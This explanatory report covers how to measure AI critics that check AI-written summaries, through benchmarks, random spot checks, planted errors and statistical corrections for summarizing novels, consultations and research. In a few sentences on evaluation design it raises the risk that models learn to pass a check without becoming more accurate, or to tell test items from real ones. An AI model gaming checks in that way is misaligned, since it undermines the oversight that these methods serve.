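*FABLES* also tested models as checkers, on 723 claims about seven of the books. Only 69 of the claims were unfaithful. Claude 3 Opus, given the whole book, was the best at finding them, but scored only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unfaithful claims it found with the share of its reports that were right.

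GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 with the whole book, and 0.26 with only the quotations that the human readers cited as evidence. A short quotation that is enough for someone who knows the book may not be enough for a model that doesn't, and the same could be true of a human rater.

NoCha gives both of the rates that matter for a critic, because half of its claims are true:

| Model | False claims caught | True claims wrongly rejected |
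|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 23% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 45% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 84% | 40% |

GPT-4o did best overall, judging 55.8 percent of pairs correctly. It judged 77 percent of single claims correctly, which is the fairer figure to compare with the human readers' 97 percent. If it checked a summary with 19 true claims and one false one with 77 percent accuracy, it would wrongly dispute about four true claims and have a roughly one-in-four chance of missing the false one.

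The models did worse when a claim depended on more of the book. On a subset of the pairs, the commercial models averaged 60 percent accuracy when one or two sentences could settle the claim and 42 percent when it took the whole book. Among the claims that three of the researchers checked, 17 percent of Claude 3 Opus's correct verdicts and 66 percent of Gemini Flash 1.5's came with wrong reasons. Counting only verdicts would overrate such a critic, because the rater has to check the reason.

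Another experiment shows why a critic that does well on short texts may fail on long ones. Karpinska and colleagues tested models on claims about stories in four collections, giving them either the one relevant story or the whole collection, about 129,000 tokens. The claims and evidence were the same in both cases, but Claude 3 Opus's accuracy fell by as much as 44.5 percentage points with the whole collection, while the Gemini models' accuracy fell only slightly. OpenAI's code critic worked mostly on short pieces of code, so its success is weak evidence that a critic would do well on novels.

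These are models from 2024, and later ones do better. *LongNovel* (August 2026) has the most recent results for summaries of novels. Models received between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens of text with one summary, and had to decide whether the summary contained invented content. Half of the summaries did. The table shows the average of two rates, the share of flawed summaries caught and the share of sound ones passed:

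| Model | 16,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 78.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 67% |

The longest texts had only 100 summaries, so these figures are rough. The 95 percent intervals are 75 to 90 percent for DeepSeek and 58 to 76 percent for Claude. Still, length no longer seems to harm every model. At 100,000 tokens, a majority vote of these three models did no better than DeepSeek alone.

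A second measure in the same study implies that DeepSeek's two error rates were almost equal at the longest length, so it caught about 83 percent of flawed summaries and raised a false alarm on about 17 percent of sound ones. If 30 percent of summaries have a serious flaw, a summary passed by a critic with these rates still has an 8 percent chance of having one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which caught about 67 percent of flawed summaries and raised a false alarm on about 33 percent of sound ones, the chance is 17 percent.

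Those figures are probably too favorable for real use. Many of the errors in *LongNovel* were planted, and none of its eight error types is an omission. But the study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. Raters could also easily dismiss some of the false alarms, since models sometimes objected to a sentence and then proposed a correction identical to the original.

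### Random spot checks

To spot-check a critic, the developer draws summaries at random from those the critic has reviewed, and somebody reads each source in full and lists the summary's flaws. This requires neither planted flaws nor popular books. Comparing the lists with the critic's reports gives the critic's recall and false-alarm rate on the summaries it has to judge. If the developer draws only from summaries in which the critic reported no serious flaw, the check directly measures how often such summaries are flawed anyway.

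If a share *q* of the summaries is flawed and someone checks *n* of them, the chance of seeing at least one flawed summary is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

At an error rate of 5 percent, 59 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. If all 59 checks are clean, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 5 percent. More generally, after *n* clean checks, the upper limit *q* on the error rate at 95 percent confidence is the solution of (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 clean checks.

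Small samples leave a lot of room for error. In Fox and colleagues' audit of medical notes, an outside clinician examined 12 randomly chosen errors that AI reviewers had confirmed, and agreed that all 12 were errors. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true share of correct reports still extends down to 76 percent.

That check also measured only false alarms, since a sample of reported errors doesn't include the unreported ones. In a separate check, a physician reviewed nine suspected errors that the AI reviewers had considered important but rejected under their strict standard, and judged all nine genuine.

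The formula assumes that the checks are independent, but checks of claims about the same novel are not. A summarizer that confuses Clara's brother with the schoolteacher may get six claims wrong at once. Sixty claims from three novels therefore provide much less evidence than sixty claims from sixty novels.

The sample also has to be random. If raters check the summaries that look suspicious, or the books that are quickest to read, the error rate they find doesn't apply to the rest. The critic must have no way to tell which summaries will be checked. If the developer uses the same 50 books every time, training may improve the critic only on those books. The simplest precaution is to draw the sample after the critic has written its reports. With planted flaws, the altered text itself could reveal that it is a test. OpenAI checked for this by training models to tell altered code from unaltered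 code, and found that small models did poorly.

Even a random sample will usually miss rare but grave errors. Suppose one in 1,000 summaries of safety reports leaves out a fatal defect. A random sample of 59 summaries has only a 6 percent chance of including one of these, and a 95 percent chance would take a sample of nearly 3,000. It makes more sense to plant such errors and see whether the critic flags them.

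### How to spend 100 hours

Suppose a developer has 100 rater hours for summaries of novels. Rating one summary with the critic's help takes 15 minutes. Reading a book takes 12 hours, and judging five summaries of it claim by claim takes another 11, as in *FABLES*. Using raters who have already read the book therefore reduces the time per book from 23 hours to 11.

| Plan | Summaries rated with critiques | Summaries checked in full |
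|---|---|---|
| Spend all the time on critiques | 400 | 0 |
| Read two new books | 216 | 10 |
| Read four new books | 32 | 20 |
| Hire people who have read four books | 224 | 20 |

The first plan produces the most ratings but no information about the critic's recall. More ratings average out the raters' mistakes, but they don't correct for flaws that the critic never reports. Reading four new books takes nearly all the time. People who have already read the source can check just as many summaries and leave more than half of the hours for ratings.

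If the developer draws four books at random, checks one summary of each and finds no serious flaw, the error rate could still be as high as 53 percent (3/n is a poor approximation for so small a sample). Checking 59 novels would take 708 hours for the reading alone, while reading 59 reports of 8,000 words would take about 59 hours. A proper spot check is therefore practical for short reports, but a developer who summarizes novels has to rely more on planted flaws.

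The four books provide more evidence about individual claims. Twenty summaries contain about 480 claims, of which 24 would be false if the error rate were 5 percent. If the critic reported 14 of those, its estimated recall would be 58 percent, give or take 20 points. The margin of error would be somewhat wider in practice because errors within a book are related.

Planted errors can narrow that range with little work. NoCha's readers usually wrote 6 to 10 pairs of claims an hour, so ten hours would yield roughly 80 false claims to put into summaries. That would reduce the margin to about 11 points and require 40 ratings. Comparing the critic's catch rates on planted and natural errors then shows whether the planted ones are a fair test. If the critic catches 90 percent of the planted errors and 58 percent of the natural ones, the developer should believe the lower figure.

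For a critic that nobody has tested on novels, this last combination of 184 ratings, 20 full checks and about 80 planted errors seems the best use of the time. Later batches could need fewer full checks. But the developer should test again whenever the summarizer, the critic or the type of book changes. The developer should also test again after training the summarizer against the critic, because the flaws that remain will tend to be the ones the critic misses.

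## Summaries of document collections that nobody has read

A developer can find people who have already read a popular novel, but often nobody has read an entire document collection. If a city asks residents whether to close its main street to cars and gets 10,000 replies, each resident has read only their own, and the officials who decide may read only a summary.

The documents in a collection can also contradict one another. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier findings that models summarizing conflicting studies tend to report a consensus that does not exist. Many of the most important claims in such a summary are about quantity, such as "most respondents object" or "no study found harm".

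People who haven't read a collection of opinions can still judge whether a summary of it represents their own. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 people each wrote their opinion on a public issue, then rated how well an AI summary of other people's opinions represented it. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to test 18 summarizers, which tended to under-represent minority views. Ordinary AI judges were a poor replacement for the human raters, because their ratings never correlated above 0.4 with the human ones. One limitation of this method is that people who find their view in a summary still don't know how many others share it.

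### Why quotes cannot show what most people think

Suppose the summary of the 10,000 replies says that most respondents object to closing the street. A critic disputes this and quotes five supporters, and a program confirms that the quotes are genuine. The rater now knows that at least five people support the closure, which could be true whether 5 percent or 95 percent of respondents object. If a second critic quotes five objectors, the rater still can't tell which side is larger.

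To refute the claim with quotes alone, the critic would have to quote 5,000 people who do not object. If the replies average 40 words, that is 200,000 words, or 25 hours of reading at the pace of OpenAI's book readers. Showing more text around each quote doesn't help, because a reply doesn't show how many others agree with it.

### Three checks

A critic can refute a claim that contains "no" or "all" by quoting one counterexample. If the summary says that no respondent mentioned ambulances, one quote about ambulances from a paramedic is enough. But a critic that finds no counterexample may have searched badly. *ScalableRAG* (2026), a system that answers questions about document collections, instructs its model that zero matches usually mean a bad search, and that it must try at least three strategies before concluding that something is absent.

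For a claim such as "most respondents object", the developer can have a model fill in a table with one row per reply, marking each as an objection, support or unclear. A program then counts the rows. Results from *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this is more reliable than asking a model for the total directly. *CorpusQA* tested models on questions that required counting or comparing facts across many documents, such as company reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80 percent correctly when the documents came to about 128,000 tokens, but 51 percent at a million. When a search program gave it only the most relevant passages, its accuracy at a million tokens was 17 percent.

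The researchers took their correct answers from a table that several models had filled in by majority vote. People who checked 2,000 of the records agreed with at least 94 percent in each of two subject areas, and a second check upheld the models' answer in every disagreement. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers had discarded any document on which the models did not reach a majority. The entries were also facts, such as a company's revenue, which are easier to classify than opinions.

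The third check is for people to read a random sample. The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share who object and n is the number of replies in the sample. With 400 replies and a share near one half, the margin is about 5 percentage points. It would be almost the same for a million replies as for 10,000. Reading 400 replies takes about two hours. If 58 percent of them object, the rater can accept that most respondents do. If 52 percent object, the true share could be anywhere from 47 to 57 percent, and narrowing the margin to 2 points would mean reading about 1,900 replies.

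| Check | What it does well | Main weakness | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted counterexample | Refutes "no" and "all" | Cannot settle "most" | Under a minute |
| Table of all replies | Counts every group, however small | Can repeat the same mistake in many rows | None, unless people check rows |
| Random sample of 400 | Estimates large shares | Often misses rare views | About two hours |

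Rare views can matter a great deal. If 20 wheelchair users write that they would lose their only accessible bus stop, there is a 44 percent chance that the sample includes none of their replies. The table might still include one, and a single quote would prove that the problem exists.

### Correcting the table with a sample

A table can be mostly right and still show the wrong majority. Suppose 4,600 of the 10,000 residents object. The model correctly labels 4,370 of these objections but also counts 1,030 other replies as objections, perhaps because they support the closure but complain about parking. The table then shows 5,400 objections, or 54 percent, although 87 percent of its rows are correct. To overturn that majority by pointing out wrong rows, a critic would have to show the rater 400 of them.

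A random sample can reveal the same problem with less effort on the critic's part. People read 400 replies without seeing the table's categories, and then compare. On average, they would find that the table wrongly counts 41 replies as objections and misses 9, so it overcounts by 32, or 8 percent of the sample. Subtracting 8 points from 54 gives 46 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula:

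corrected share = p̂ − (1/m) × Σ(Ŷ − Y).

Here p̂ is the share of replies that the table counts as objections, and m is the number of replies that people read. For each of those m replies, Ŷ is 1 if the table counts it as an objection, and Y is 1 if the readers do. Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*. The estimate is right on average even when the table is biased, as long as the sample is random and the readers classify the replies correctly.

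In the example, the corrected figure has a margin of error of a little over 3 points, so the true share lies between about 43 and 49 percent and the summary is wrong. The sample alone would have given 41 to 51 percent, which is too wide a range to show whether the summary is wrong. Correcting only the 400 rows that people read would not be enough. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that this can leave a bias, because the model's mistakes remain in all the other rows.

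*High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) applied the method to a large collection of tweets, using 1,000 that people had labeled, and corrected the results separately for each political camp. The city should do the same before it compares drivers with cyclists, because the model's error rate may differ between the two groups.

### An early critic for summaries of several papers

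In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) tested a critic on summaries of research papers. They used 200 questions from the search records of their employer, Elicit, whose software searches and summarizes research. For each question, a model received the abstracts of eight papers and wrote a summary with citations. The critic then took one sentence at a time, read only the abstracts cited for it, and judged whether they supported it. The model revised the summary using the critiques of the unsupported sentences.

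In one case, the summary said a study had found that family doctors with their own budgets got shorter waiting times for their patients. The critic pointed out that the abstract only said the study had looked into this, without giving the result.

The table shows the estimated number of hallucinations per summary. George and Stuhlmüller counted any claim that the abstracts did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true.

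| Model | Before critique | After critique |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 | 1.24 |

These figures are two-thirds of what the automatic check reported. The researchers inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with 66 percent of the "unsupported" verdicts and all of the "supported" ones. The size of the reduction is less certain, because the same kind of check counted errors before and after the revision, and a model could learn to pass the check without becoming more accurate.

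Checking one sentence at a time seems to have mattered. When GPT-4 instead looked for errors in the whole summary at once and then revised it, the number of detected hallucinations rose by more than a third. Later research agents also had trouble revising their own work. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68 percent of the reports that Perplexity's Sonar agent produced after reflecting on its first draft contained no citations.

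The Elicit critic could catch some errors of quantity, typically a claim that two abstracts supported a statement when only one did. But it could not have verified a claim that no study found harm, because it was given only the cited abstracts. If the search had missed a paper that reported harm, the critic would have missed it too.

### Research reports written by AI agents

Research agents search the web, read what they find and write a report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and more than 80 percent led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims citing them. An AI judge made these decisions and also counted as unsupported any claim it was unsure about.

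More searching made the citations less reliable. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4. The links stayed just as relevant, so a rater who only glanced at the cited pages would not have noticed the drop.

Results vary a lot between tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites citation accuracy of 78 to 94 percent on *DeepResearch Bench* (2025). It also cites a later test, based on real user requests, in which the best system scored only 65 percent for citation quality. Even accurate citations take time to check. Gemini's research agent averaged 111 supported citations per report on *DeepResearch Bench*. At 45 seconds per passage, a rater would need almost an hour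 and a half to check them all.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such errors in three multi-agent systems by comparing what each agent wrote with the material it had received. Agents that summarized one page at a time made mistakes in 1 percent of sentences in one system and 15 percent in another. In the third system, Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarized all the pages from a search made mistakes in 62 percent of sentences. Missing citations also count as mistakes, and the systems used different models, so the gap does not isolate the effect of combining documents. Still, a developer who can check only part of the process should probably start with the step that combines documents.

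There is some evidence that critics help people check these reports. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to judge claims in AI-written reports on questions from their own fields, and hid test claims with known answers among the rest. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8 percent of the test claims correctly. Four out of five test claims were unsupported, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 80 percent.

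The specialists then acted as auditors. When an AI checker disagreed with the current verdict on a claim, it had to submit its evidence, and a specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9 percent. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the same claims several times.

In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students reviewed research papers with and without an AI-written report on each paper's claims. With the report, they found 9.4 known issues per paper in 25 minutes, compared with 5.6 in 96 minutes without it. However, each student had only one paper to check at a time and could open it whenever the report seemed doubtful.

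### What expert judgment costs

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, ten specialists spent more than 120 hours evaluating 40 summaries, or about three hours of specialist time per summary. The summaries covered ten medical questions, with one summary by a specialist and three by AI models for each question. Five specialists scored each summary, for a total of 200 evaluations.

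The specialists preferred the human-written summary in 26 of 50 comparisons, although the best model, Claude Sonnet, scored almost as high as the human writers for correctness (9.12 versus 9.14 out of 10). They correctly identified the human-written summary 64 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. One of their main complaints about the AI summaries was that important references were missing. A critic that reads only the cited papers cannot find that flaw, but specialists with an average of 22 years of medical experience often can, and they are probably the closest available substitute for people who have already read the collection.

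### How British officials analyze consultations

The British government has published evaluations of two AI tools that sort replies to public consultations. Each tool drafts a list of themes, officials edit the list, and the tool then assigns each reply to the themes it mentions, producing a table of the kind described above.

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people checked 87,738 responses. In the main phase, one reviewer checked each response and left the themes from the tool, Consult, unchanged 73 percent of the time. In an earlier phase, two reviewers checked the same responses and agreed exactly on 65 percent. The evaluation concludes that reviewers agreed with Consult more than with each other.

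That comparison favors the tool, because all the reviewers started from its answers. If two people independently edit the same draft, each version will usually be closer to the draft than to the other version, even if the draft is poor. The median check took 19 seconds, which is enough to read a short reply, but reviewers working that quickly may be more inclined to accept what they see. On replies from a website campaign, Consult's agreement score with each of two reviewers was below 0.5 out of 1. In the next phase, with one reviewer per reply, it was about 0.86. The evaluation calls this encouraging but doesn't explain the increase.

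The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a fairer test, in which people assigned themes without seeing the tool's choices. The tool scored 0.75 on that test, compared with 0.93 when reviewers saw its choices and corrected them. The department acknowledges the risk that reviewers follow the tool, but this may not explain the whole gap because the two tests used different questions.

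In the blind test, the tool found 90 percent of the themes that people assigned to a reply, but people agreed with only 71 percent of the themes it assigned. Those averages imply that it counted roughly a quarter more mentions than people did. Its ranking of themes was much closer to theirs, with a correlation of 0.86. A rater could therefore trust a claim that noise was the most common concern more than a claim that 54 percent of respondents mentioned it.

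In normal use, officials check the list of themes against a random sample of replies. The department's calculator suggests 120 replies for a consultation with 5,000 replies and 15 themes, if each theme appears in at least 5 percent of them. Checking which replies the tool assigned to each theme is optional, so officials may use the counts without verifying them. The department's guidance recommends phrases like "a dominant view was" over exact percentages, partly because people who answer consultations do not represent the public, but calling a view "dominant" is still a claim about quantity. The tool's confidence intervals measure only the uncertainty from sampling, so they would not reveal an overcount like the city's 8 points.

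In a third case, people may have read only a small part of the collection. *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (Think Digital Partners, 2025) reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. At 19 seconds per response, they could have checked about 4,200, or one in twelve. That is more than enough for a good estimate of the tool's errors if they chose the responses at random and judged them before seeing its answers.

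Lawyers face a similar problem when they search large collections for evidence. Irons and colleagues mention commercial tools that compile tables of details from legal documents. If such a tool also sorts documents by relevance, lawyers will probably read the ones it selects, so they will notice any that are irrelevant. To find out what it missed, they would need to read a random sample of the documents it rejected.
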